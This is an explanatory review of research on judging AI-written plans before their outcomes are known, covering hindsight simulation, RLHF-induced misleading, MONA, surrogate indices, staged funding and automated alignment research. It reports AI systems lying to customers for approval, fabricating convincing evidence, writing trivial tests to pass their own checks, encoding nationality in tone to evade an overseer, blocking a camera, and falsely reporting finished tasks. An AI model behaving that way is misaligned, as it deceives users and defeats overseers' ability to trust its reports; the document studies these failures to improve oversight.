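With immediate feedback, the simulated customer chose as soon as the conversations ended. With *hindsight simulation*, it chose after deciding what to buy and learning from the world model whether its purchase had the required feature. The table shows the results for Llama 2 after reinforcement learning, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

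| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by the 70-billion model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

During training on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose steadily while true utility fell. A chatbot that sold nothing would have scored 0, and no purchase can score below −1, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something unsuitable.

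Training on simulated outcomes made true utility positive but left customers less satisfied, perhaps because an honest chatbot sometimes has to disappoint them. The same pattern appeared for restaurant recommendations and online courses. Training on shopping also affected Llama 3's scores on unrelated tests of whether it invents facts, where higher is better. It averaged 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after hindsight simulation.

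### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to try the two versions of Llama 3. Each person shopped in one of ten scenarios and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and the researchers used this choice to measure regret.

| Result with people | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with simulated outcomes |
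|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally until they learned what they had bought. Their first ratings correlated with true utility for the chatbot trained with simulated outcomes, but the researchers found no significant correlation for the one trained on immediate feedback. Training on approval may therefore have made approval a worse predictor of utility. If a manager had checked that her scores predicted results, she would need to check again after the company trained its system on those scores.

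The shoppers spent about five minutes on an imaginary purchase, with a requirement the researchers gave them. They could ask only about the feature or the price, and they read answers the chatbots had written in advance. People spending their own money might ask harder questions.

### What a simulation has to get right

The training relied on simulated customers, so it matters whether they judge as people do. In a separate test, 30 people judged each of ten scenarios, and the simulated customer preferred the same store as the majority in all ten. This suggests that the simulated customers are realistic, but ten scenarios are too few to rule out a true agreement rate as low as about 70%. Both chatbots were also far smaller than the best models of 2026, so a current system might react more or less strongly to the same training.

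A customer can also learn too little from an outcome. In another example, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Option A had them for $950 and option B had them for $770. A chatbot trained with simulated outcomes recommended A as the only suitable option. The customer would later find that A had the right racks and be content, without hearing about B. True utility would be 770/950, or 0.81. The manager has the same problem when she sees results only for the proposals she funds.

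Liang and colleagues call this *partial hindsight*, because the customer sees the outcome of only one choice. They also tried *oracle hindsight*, which also reveals how the rejected options would have turned out. A real company would rarely have this information.

Outcomes can also arrive after the simulation ends. The researchers prove that a longer simulation brings the judge's feedback closer to what it would be with the whole future in view. If each month counts $\gamma$ times as much as the month before, the share of the total possible value that can fall outside a simulation of *m* months is

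$$\gamma^{m}$$

With $\gamma$ at 0.95, a three-month simulation misses up to 86% of the value, and a three-year simulation up to 16%. Three months might be enough to judge a television, but would miss most of a five-year business strategy.

The biggest obstacle for research proposals is the world model, which has to predict the results of experiments rather than just report whether a product has a feature, as it does when simulating a shopping trip. The AI judges in the previous section predicted experimental results well only under favourable conditions.

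Liang and colleagues argue that a chatbot has no incentive to exploit the world model's mistakes, because the chatbot's words don't influence those mistakes. This is convincing when the chatbot describes existing products, but a world model needs a proposal, or at least a summary of its method, to predict the result. If it overestimates how well a certain kind of method works, training will favour proposals that use that method, however plainly the system describes them. Hindsight simulation would then protect the judge from persuasive wording but not from plans whose results the simulator overestimates. A real pilot would avoid the simulator's errors but take longer.

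### A dispute about models that mislead people

In Liang's shopping task, the chatbot had access to the truth and an obvious incentive to hide it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that ordinary training can make models misleading even when their developers do nothing to encourage it.

The researchers used two tasks with known answers. In one, a version of Llama 2 answered a two-choice question about a story and argued for its answer. In the other, the model DeepSeek-Coder wrote programs. For the story questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's evaluations of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models' answers. For programming, they rewarded each program for passing its two simplest tests, because people who checked programs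 usually wrote only a few simple tests.

After training, 35 people judged the answers about stories, with three minutes per answer and the full story in front of them. Ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more when they were right, and neither knew whether an answer or program came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
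|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved their outputs more often. The trained story model made up more convincing evidence and gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that still passed the judges' tests. In one case, its program passed all of a judge's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, while the untrained model's program failed the judge's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

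When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model became more accurate, and its wrong outputs misled people far less often. The researchers concluded that the models had learned to exploit people's weaknesses because the rewards were flawed.

### What the re-examination found

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that much of the effect could have come from faults in the training code. They had planned to build on the original work and became suspicious when their trained models chose either answer A or answer B almost every time.

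The first fault was that the reward model received the question, the possible answers and the model's argument, but not the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text.

The model that answered the questions usually lacked the necessary information too, and in those cases it could only guess and then defend its guess. The code cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens to a few hundred each. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened versions and judged that about 88% of the shortened ones no longer contained enough information to settle the question.

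The critics then repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave both models the full stories, switched to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and asked for the reasoning before the answer. They also revised the reward model's instructions. Reward and accuracy both rose, with accuracy reaching above 70%. In the original set-up, the reward had risen while accuracy fell from about 52% to 50%.

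In another run, the critics again removed most of the story text but kept the new model and instructions. Accuracy stayed close to guessing but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model could not learn to answer correctly, but it may not explain why accuracy fell in the original experiment. The critics did not test whether the new model or the new instructions prevented the fall.

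They also did not repeat the tests with human judges, the training with the task-specific reward model, or the programming experiment. The code for that experiment cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, though the critics would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect.

### The original authors' reply

The original researchers replied that they had meant the reward model to be flawed. They argued that withholding the story imitated the situation of people with too little time to check a long document. They had not told the model to deceive anyone or rewarded it for deception. They also noted that popular training software often shortens texts, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this.

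Chandna and colleagues point out that the paper mentioned neither the shortened stories nor the missing ones. In the earlier research the paper cited as a precedent, judges who couldn't read the whole text had other help, such as verified quotations or a debate between two models. The critics accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and that this has happened in real products trained on their users' feedback. They dispute whether this experiment shows how often it happens in ordinary training.

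The critics are right that the story experiment is poor evidence about ordinary RLHF, because a developer who has the story can give it to the reward model. The human results still show that the trained models misled people who had the story in front of them, but they don't show that a well-run training process would produce such models.

For plans, the missing information is harder to supply. Neither the model that writes a research proposal nor the reward model that scores it can check whether the experiments will work. The set-up that the critics call unrealistic for questions about stories is therefore fairly close to the manager's situation. Their partial re-run is still a reason for caution, because the newer model learned little without the full stories but did not become less accurate. Nobody showed its arguments to people, so we don't know whether they had become more misleading.

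### Approving one step at a time

Hindsight feedback has its own weakness when an AI system takes several steps and can influence how its results look. Suppose the system chooses the test for whether a research project has succeeded, then designs the method. If its reward depends on the final result, it can learn to choose an easy test.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) reports a small version of this with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model. The model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Correct tests earned a reward even if they covered only part of the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that a trivial program could pass because they all had the same correct answer. It earned a high reward, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had kept back.

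This is *reward hacking*, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers would not want. It is *multi-step* reward hacking because the easy tests and the trivial program work only in combination. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such combinations because it judges each step partly by the rewards that come later. At step *i*, the model learns to maximise the expected value of

$$r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots$$

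where *r* is the reward at each step and $\gamma$ is how much a reward counts compared with the same reward one step earlier. The method that Farquhar and colleagues propose is *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval*, or MONA. It replaces the sum with

$$r^I_i + r^A_i$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward for the step and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later on. The optimisation is myopic, or short-sighted, because later rewards don't count. The approval is not, because the overseer thinks ahead.

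With MONA, the model earns no extra reward for writing an easy test that its program later passes. Given the same rewards at each step, the model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests than the ordinary model, but its programs did better on the hidden tests. This improvement did not require the overseer to notice that the tests were too easy.

### Hiding information from the overseer

In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan using only the rewritten version. The researchers invented the applications so that nationality always predicted the correct decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time.

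After ordinary training, the model did better than it could have without using nationality, although it almost never mentioned nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion. When the researchers changed only the nationality on applications, the model's performance dropped sharply. With MONA, the model did about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing the nationality made little difference.

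The researchers then replaced the overseer's opinion with a simulated result. A fixed copy of the model read each rewritten application and made the loan decision, and the quality of that decision served as the approval for the rewriting step. The model again learned to hide nationality in the tone.

In a direct reply to Liang and colleagues, Farquhar and colleagues cite this experiment. They think it will be safer to train future superhuman systems on foresight feedback and to use other methods against deception within a single step. The two sets of results are compatible. In the shopping task, the simulated outcome revealed the chatbot's lie, while in the loan task, the outcome looked good because the model had broken the rule.

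### When each method fails

MONA would not have stopped the chatbot from lying about the television. The lie takes one step and the customer approves of it at once, so there is no later reward to remove. The same is true of a proposal that the system writes in one step and the manager scores immediately. With only one step, MONA has the same objective as ordinary training on her approval. MONA would help only if the system also carried out the project and could influence later measurements.

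| Behaviour | Approval before the outcome, one step at a time | Approval after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot lies about a television | Training rewards the lie if the customer believes it | Training penalises the lie once the customer learns the truth |
| Rewritten application hides nationality in its tone | Training gives no reward for the better loan decision | Training rewards the hidden information |

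Training on approval given before the outcome also depends on the overseer's ability to recognise a good step. The experts who scored the Stanford AI proposals were too optimistic about them, and their scores barely predicted which would do best. A system trained on those scores would learn what impressed the experts, and having them judge one step at a time would not correct their forecasts.

A good idea can also look bad in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first took it for a blunder and later considered it brilliant. A system trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved it. Rewarding the result is safe in Go because the rules define winning exactly. But when the measure of success may be wrong, a strategy nobody understands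 could be brilliant or could be a way of exploiting the measure.

Because of this drawback, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They expected it to become useful once systems could hide their reward hacking from the people monitoring them.

### How to produce the approval

Farquhar and colleagues describe several ways for an overseer to produce the approval, ranked by how much each depends on outcomes. The safest is for the overseer to ask whether a step would help them finish the task themselves. This is very restrictive, since it rules out any plan the overseer could not carry out. The researchers usually prefer a looser version, in which the overseer predicts how useful the step will be if the AI continues the work.

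Another option is to ask a stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. This can improve the forecasts but may bring back the original problem. In the loan task, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a good decision. The overseer would then reward the hidden information without knowing it was there. An AI judge that forecasts results could create the same problem for the manager by accurately predicting a misleading measurement.

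Simulated outcomes are even less safe. Observing the real outcome and passing the reward back to every earlier step is ordinary reinforcement learning. Hindsight simulation, as Liang and colleagues use it, seems closest to a method in the lower half of the ranking, in which the overseer finishes the task in a simulator. That method fails if the AI can steer the overseer into completing a trick the AI has started.

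Heath tested what happens when a trained model supplies the approval, using a simple grid game from the original MONA experiments. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera watches, but it can block the camera and score twice. In the original results, ordinary training led to cheating 91.5% of the time. MONA with perfect approval eliminated the cheating, and the agent behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

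With the best learned approver, the agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It mostly failed to do the task at all, probably because Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that has barely learned to push boxes has had little chance to learn to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

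A company could also try to improve the overseer's foresight with results that its own system did not produce, as with the forecasting model in the previous section that learned from published experiments. Farquhar and colleagues warn against basing approval on the consequences of the agent's own actions. Using results from other people's projects would not reward the agent for manipulating its own results. But the overseer could still learn to trust measurements that a system can distort, and none of these experiments combined an overseer trained this way with approval given before the outcome.

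## Approving and following plans whose outcomes arrive late

A manager who can't tell from a proposal whether it will work can still reduce the damage from a wrong guess by checking the claims that are checkable today, asking for dated predictions, running small trials, using early results where that is safe, keeping records, and committing money gradually. Nobody appears to have tested this whole procedure on AI-written plans, so the case for it rests on studies of single steps and on arithmetic.

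### Approving a plan by reading it

People already approve AI plans before anyone carries them out, mostly when the AI is an *agent*, a system that takes actions such as making payments or editing files. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied this with 248 people recruited online. An agent built on GPT-3.5 wrote step-by-step plans for six everyday tasks, such as repaying a credit card, and then carried them out in a simulation. Three of the six plans were flawed. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct each action during execution, some could do both, and some could do neither.

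Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right result. Those who could not edit the plans trusted flawed ones about 87% of the time, which was about how often they trusted sound ones.

The researchers' own grades of the plans also did not reliably predict results. The credit card task had a flawed plan, but the agent succeeded 78% of the time when nobody stepped in, so people who trusted that plan were usually right to. The task of planning a trip to Japan had a perfect plan, but the agent succeeded only 6% of the time without intervention because it often chose an itinerary that did not fit the request.

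Editing the plan improved results slightly on one task and worsened them on others. A currency exchange always failed without editing and succeeded 10% to 13% of the time with it. Setting an alarm, where the plan was already sound, succeeded 89% to 95% of the time without editing and 75% to 82% with it. Correcting the agent during execution raised success on the trip task from 6% to 23%. He et al. conclude that user involvement helps more consistently during execution than during planning. However, the trip was the only task where involvement during execution helped by a statistically significant amount, and average success was 54% with no involvement and 56% with both kinds.

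These were short tasks with known right answers. Approving a research proposal by reading it is probably harder.

### Checking what can be checked now

The manager first sorts each proposal's claims into those she can check today and those she can't. For example, she can open a dataset to see whether it records speakers' ages, but she can't yet find out whether the method will cut errors by a fifth. Sorting the claims might take an hour or two per proposal, and an AI critic could draw up the list.

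The execution study by Si and colleagues gives examples of what she might catch. The AI proposal "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting" relied on two datasets that lacked the speaker information its experiments needed. "Entropy-Guided Prompt Mutation" included a comparison method that does not work on models whose internals are hidden. Anyone could have found both problems before the project began. Researchers changed the datasets 18 times across the 24 AI ideas and 11 times across the 19 human ones, although some of those changes were improvements rather than repairs.

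A plan can also leave an important choice open. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a review in which an agent checks a plan for important unresolved choices and asks the user about them before starting work that depends on the answers. For example, a research proposal may not specify which existing method the team will compare its new one with. The team can then pick a weak method for the comparison after seeing the results.

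Passing these checks is little evidence for the central claim, and a long list of confirmed details could make a weak idea look solid. The checks are not working if projects keep stalling on things somebody could have looked up, or if proposals that pass every check still fail as often as before.

### Dated predictions with probabilities

When the manager can't check a claim, she can ask the author to predict what will happen, by what date and with what probability. Staff at a large grant-maker do this when they investigate a grant. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) gives the example of being 70% confident that a grantee will reach a milestone within a year. An AI author can write such predictions in seconds, so most of the work is in checking them later. The predictions have to be precise, since *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) reports that people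 often state long-range forecasts too vaguely for anyone to judge them.

The *Brier score* measures how good the probabilities were. If $p_i$ is the stated probability and $o_i$ is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score for *n* predictions is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Here is an invented example for one proposal.

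| Prediction | Probability | Happened | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team has the data by 15 January | 0.9 | Yes | 0.01 |
| The code runs on all of it by 31 January | 0.8 | Yes | 0.04 |
| The method beats the best existing one by 28 February | 0.7 | No | 0.49 |
| It also does so on a second dataset by 31 March | 0.6 | No | 0.36 |

The errors add up to 0.90, so the Brier score is 0.225, slightly better than always predicting 50%. But the author did well only on the routine milestones. On the two predictions about whether the method works, the author's score was 0.425, much worse than always predicting 50%.

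The score rewards authors for stating the probability they believe. An author who believes the probability is *p* and states *q* can expect a penalty of $p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$, which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. Authors could still score well by choosing easy predictions, so the manager should write the questions herself and put the same ones to every author.

She also needs many predictions. If an author says 70% every time and the events happen 70% of the time, the author's expected score is 0.21, which is 0.04 better than always saying 50%. But the score on a single prediction has a standard deviation of about 0.18, so it would take roughly 84 independent predictions for that advantage to be twice the standard error. She should therefore score an AI system across many proposals rather than judge one proposal by four predictions.

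The grant-maker Open Philanthropy had recorded 2,850 predictions by March 2022. Of the 1,345 that were due, staff had scored 743, with a Brier score of 0.217. The probabilities were about right overall, though staff were overconfident when they said 90% or more. They found no clear link between accuracy and a prediction's time horizon. This only weakly supports trusting five-year forecasts, because just 13% of the predictions had horizons of four years or more. Staff were also waiting to score many of the overdue predictions until the grants came up for renewal, so the scored ones may not be typical.

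GiveWell, which recommends charities, reviewed 198 resolved forecasts out of 660 from 2021 to 2023 and concluded that its forecasting still needed a lot of work. Neither organisation's record shows that writing predictions led to better grants. A growing number of overdue, unscored predictions is the clearest sign that making them has become a formality.

### Piloting ten plans instead of trusting one rating

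Small trials can make up for poor ratings. Suppose an AI system offers 100 plans whose quality follows a bell curve, and the judges' ratings correlate with quality at 0.2. That is fairly generous, since the eight correlations that Si and colleagues measured ranged from −0.32 to 0.21. The highest of 100 ratings typically lies 2.51 standard deviations above the average, so the top-rated plan is better than an average plan by about

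$$0.2 \times 2.51 \approx 0.50$$

standard deviations of quality.

Now suppose the manager pilots the ten top-rated plans and chooses the one with the best pilot. Assume that a pilot's result correlates with quality at 0.7 and that its errors are unrelated to the judges' errors. The ten plans' ratings average 1.73 standard deviations above the mean, which makes the plans themselves about 0.35 better than average. They still differ in quality almost as much as the full 100, because the ratings barely sorted them. The best of ten pilots typically lies 1.54 standard deviations above the average pilot, so the total gain is

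$$0.2 \times 1.73 + 0.68 \times 1.54 \approx 1.40$$

The 0.7 has become 0.68 because quality varies slightly less among the ten than among all 100.

| Top-rated plans piloted | Expected gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| None (choose the top-rated plan) | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 1.40 |
| 20 | 1.55 |
| All 100 | 1.76 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few pilots. With only ten proposals, as in the manager's case, choosing the top-rated one gains 0.31, piloting the top-rated four gains 0.88 and piloting all ten gains 1.08. Even if her ratings were worthless, piloting ten proposals chosen at random would gain 1.08.

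Carrying out one idea in the Stanford study cost about $2,660 in pay. Ten pilots of ten hours each would cost $2,000 at the same $20 an hour. But nobody has measured how well a ten-hour pilot predicts the result of such a project, and the calculation depends on the assumed 0.7.

Pilot results also regress to the mean. The best pilot result looks about 1.5 standard deviations better than the average result, but the plan behind it is only about 1.05 standard deviations better than the average plan piloted.

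### When one source's ratings are too high

Suppose 50 of the 100 plans come from system A and 50 from system B, and A's ratings average one standard deviation higher than B's. If the two systems are equally good, this difference in ratings does little harm. The top-rated plan will come from A about 94% of the time, but the gain falls only from 0.50 to 0.47, because the manager is effectively choosing from A's 50 plans.

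It matters much more if A's plans are worse. If they average 0.5 standard deviations below B's, the top-rated plan will typically be no better than an average plan from B, so rating gains nothing over picking one of B's plans at random. Piloting the ten top-rated plans recovers much of the loss. It leads to a plan about 1.0 standard deviations better than B's average, even though nearly nine of the ten come from A. Piloting B's ten top-rated plans would have led to one about 1.3 better.

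A manager who doesn't know which system's ratings are inflated can protect herself by giving each a fixed share of the pilots. That also gives her results from both.

### Why a good pilot can fail at full size

A pilot's results can be accurate and still fail to predict how the full plan will perform. The company's best people may run the pilot, while ordinary staff will run the full plan. Competitors may not notice a discount offered to 100 customers but would match one offered to a million. In machine learning, a method that improves a small model may not improve a large one.

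*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports similar problems from a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Short tests include too many very active users and miss anyone who doesn't visit while the test is running. New features also attract attention that fades. When Pinterest added notification badges, the increase in daily users shrank from 7% to 2.5%.

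If pilot results correlate at 0.7 with small-scale quality, and small-scale quality correlates at only 0.5 with full-scale quality, pilot results may correlate at just 0.35 with the full-scale quality the manager cares about. The gain from piloting ten plans then falls from 1.40 to about 0.87, which is still better than relying on ratings. But if the pilots favour plans that do badly at full scale, such as those that depend on a few enthusiasts, more pilots of the same kind will not help.

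She can run a second pilot somewhere less favourable, with ordinary staff and different customers. This takes longer, but a plan that does much worse in the second pilot is unlikely to succeed in a larger third one. Someone other than the plan's author should choose how to measure success, for the same reason that an AI system should not write its own tests.

### Early measures that stand in for late outcomes

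Some results take years however much the manager spends. Doctors sometimes judge a cancer treatment by the size of a tumour instead of waiting to see how long patients live. An early measure used in this way is called a *surrogate*. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019) showed in *The Surrogate Index* how to combine several surrogates into one prediction of the long-term outcome.

The method needs two sets of data. The first contains past cases with both early measures and the late outcome. The second comes from a new experiment in which some people receive a treatment, such as job training, and only the early measures are known.

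1. Use the past cases to learn how the early measures predict the late outcome.
2. Apply that prediction to everyone in the new experiment.
3. Subtract the average prediction for the untreated people from the average for the treated people.

Suppose an online shop knows from past customers that each extra visit in the first month goes with €12 more spending over the year, and each email they open goes with €1 more. A new plan raises visits by 0.5 per customer and opened emails by 2. The index predicts an extra 0.5 × 12 + 2 × 1 = €8 per customer, eleven months before the shop can measure the year's actual spending.

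Besides a fair comparison between treated and untreated people, the method needs two conditions. *Surrogacy* requires that once we know the early measures, knowing whether someone received the treatment tells us nothing more about the late outcome. If *Y* is the late outcome, *W* the treatment, *S* the early measures and *X* what we knew beforehand, this is

$$Y \perp W \mid S, X$$

where ⊥ means "is independent of". *Comparability* requires the early measures to predict the late outcome in the new experiment just as they did in the past cases.

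If the shop's plan brings in visitors but annoys its suppliers, surrogacy fails, because the damage affects the yearly result without passing through visits or emails. The new experiment can't reveal this because the late outcome hasn't been measured. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) adds that many treatments continue after the early measurements and can go on affecting people, which is true of a five-year strategy.

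The method can work well when the conditions roughly hold. In the final version of the paper, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) applied it to a job training programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California. Over nine years, the programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points. With an index built on data from three other places in California, they could have estimated 6.1 points after a year and a half. If they had instead assumed that the average effect in those first six quarters would last, they would have estimated 11.7 points, because the benefit faded. But an index built on a single quarter's results gave 1.1 points, and in a new field nobody knows in advance how long to wait. Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of early measures that have matched long-term results before.

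### How an author can break the index

An author who knows the formula can raise the index without improving the outcome. If the shop asks an AI system for the plan with the highest predicted spending, the system might propose subject lines that get each customer to open 30 more emails. The index then rises by €30, although the customers buy nothing more. Opened emails predicted spending in the past because the customers who opened them were interested in the shop, and the new subject lines don't increase that interest.

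Athey and colleagues make the same point about clickbait advertisements, and recommend adding measures such as time spent on the website. Adding measures helps, but a system that searches through thousands of plans may find one that raises them all without achieving the intended outcome. A simulated outcome has the same weakness if the plan's author can learn what the simulator rewards.

Early gains have later reversed when people were in charge. Facebook removed some quality controls, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. Experts at the workshop thought such reversals were rare overall and mostly limited to a few areas, including content quality and pricing. They agreed that nobody can validate an index without running at least some tests to the end.

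*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compares an index based on two weeks of data with the two-month results of 200 Netflix tests. The two agreed about 95% of the time. Of the changes the index would have approved, 79% also passed at two months, but the index would have approved only 65% of all the changes that passed at two months. These figures would be consistent with only about a tenth of the tests having a clear benefit. If so, rejecting every change would have matched the two-month result about 90% of the time. The manager should therefore count the good plans an index misses and the bad ones it approves, rather than rely on overall agreement.

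### Correcting ratings with past results

Results become more useful if the manager keeps them beside the original ratings. For each source of plans, she can then forecast quality with

$$\text{forecast} = \text{average result} + b \times (\text{rating} - \text{average rating})$$

where *b* shows how much better the results tend to be when the rating is one point higher. If ratings and results are equally spread out, *b* is simply the correlation between them.

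Based on the effectiveness scores from the Stanford execution study, a human proposal can have a higher forecast than an AI proposal that was rated above it. An AI proposal rated 8 would get a forecast of 4.13 + 0.17 × (8 − 6.00) = 4.47, while a human proposal rated 6 would get 4.78 + 0.02 × (6 − 4.83) = 4.80.

That reversal is only an illustration, because the difference between the two groups' final scores could be due to chance. With so few results, the manager should move the groups' averages closer together before using them. She can estimate fairly well how much she overrates a source's plans on average from 20 or 30 results. She would need about 100 to distinguish a correlation of 0.2 between her ratings and the outcomes from no correlation, so she will learn that she overrates a source long before she learns whether her ratings can rank its plans.

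The record will mislead her if it contains only plans she liked. Sigerson and colleagues describe this problem at the online platforms, where teams usually stop tests with very good or very bad early results, so the long tests that remain are unusual. She could avoid it by choosing one of every ten pilots at random. In the example with 100 plans, that would lower the expected gain by only about 0.03 standard deviations.

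The correction requires little beyond careful record-keeping, but it goes out of date. A new version of the AI system may write better or more persuasive plans, and training the system on the manager's own ratings may make those ratings less predictive of results. If several recent forecasts in a row are too high, she should stop using the old correction and start collecting data for a new one.

### Releasing money in stages

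Finally, she can fund the plan in stages. Suppose a plan costs €100,000, has a 30% chance of working and returns €250,000 if it does. Funding it outright loses €25,000 on average. Now suppose the first stage costs €10,000 of that total, and 90% of plans that would work pass it, as do 20% of those that wouldn't. If she funds the rest only when a plan passes, 41% of plans continue. The average spending is 10,000 + 0.41 × 90,000 = €46,900 and the average return is 0.27 × 250,000 = €67,500, for an average profit of €20,600.

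The profit depends entirely on stopping some plans. If the company continues with every plan, it is back to losing €25,000, and the stages serve no purpose. People find it hard to abandon a project they have already paid for, so the manager should write down the stopping rule before the stage begins, perhaps using one of the dated predictions.

Too many decision points can also make people stop paying attention. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 software developers who use AI agents to write code. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command, without looking closely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) calls this approval fatigue and notes that a conscientious approver must track the agent's goals, its plan and everything it has done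 so far.

Approval requests may not help people judge what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80 of them, users had switched on automatic approval, some to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31 of the 290, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A manager who approves "phase two" without seeing which contracts it commits her to is in much the same position.

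The users in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) were content to set limits before an agent started or review its work afterwards, but they objected when it asked again about steps they had already approved. This suggests asking users to decide at only a few points, just before actions that are hard to reverse, such as signing a lease, dismissing staff or deleting data. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also cared about whether they could undo an action, and more than half of the developers' answers about what would make them give agents more freedom were requests for agents whose actions were limited, observable or reversible. Both studies record what people do and want, so they do not show whether reversible plans turn out better.

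Keeping a plan reversible also has disadvantages. A monthly lease usually costs more per month than a five-year one, and a company that enters a market cautiously gives its competitors time to respond. In the example above, staging improves the average result by €45,600, so it would be worthwhile only if keeping the plan reversible added less than that to the cost.

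## Overseeing AI safety research that cannot wait for outcomes

AI companies already use AI for some of the research behind decisions about whether a new system is safe. People have to judge these AI-written safety studies before they can see whether the system causes harm. A manager who funds a bad research proposal loses three months and learns something from the failure, but a company that wrongly decides a system is safe may discover its mistake only after releasing it, when nobody can undo the harm.

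Most of this work is *alignment* research, which aims to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, suggests that alignment research may be harder to hand over to AI than research on making systems more capable. Capabilities researchers can try a new training method, check the score and try again. For some alignment tasks, there may be no safe way to get this feedback. For example, testing whether a system would misuse control of a power grid would require giving it control of one.

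### The argument that reviewers will miss the errors

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, examines a plan in which each generation of AI helps to check the next. Human researchers and the current AI system study its successor and estimate the probability that it is not *scheming*, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal. This estimate is called the *overall safety assessment*. If the probability is high enough, the company deploys the successor, which then helps to assess the system after it.

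Bowkis and colleagues assume that the current system is not scheming, so it is not sabotaging the research. They argue that the assessment could still be badly wrong.

Their argument starts from the claim that safety assessments depend on *hard-to-supervise tasks*, which have no clear evaluation criteria and which people judge in systematically flawed ways. A task without clear criteria can still be easy to supervise. For example, people reliably recognise buses in photographs, though nobody can write down exact criteria for doing so. It is much harder to decide what a model's score on an honesty test implies about its behaviour once it has real power, or to combine hundreds of such results into one probability.

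Expert judgement can be flawed. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced them to give up the idea. Physics recovered because researchers kept testing their beliefs. Psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify, has corrected itself less well. AI safety researchers may not get the chance to correct their mistakes if the first decisive test is the release of a dangerous system.

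The next premise is that training leaves the errors that reviewers miss. Suppose 100 AI-written studies contain 16 errors that reviewers would catch and 4 that they would miss. Training on reviewers' approval teaches the system to avoid the errors they catch. If it does so by becoming a better researcher, it may also make fewer of the errors they miss. But reviewers approve a study with a well-hidden error as readily as a correct one, so the system could instead end up making 12 errors, all hidden. The total would fall from 20 to 12, but the number that reviewers miss would triple.

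Nobody has measured which of these happens in safety research. After Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models on human approval, people approved the models' wrong answers more often, though faults in the training code may explain part of the increase. Bowkis and colleagues also cite the developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing the task in 29% of samples. They acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

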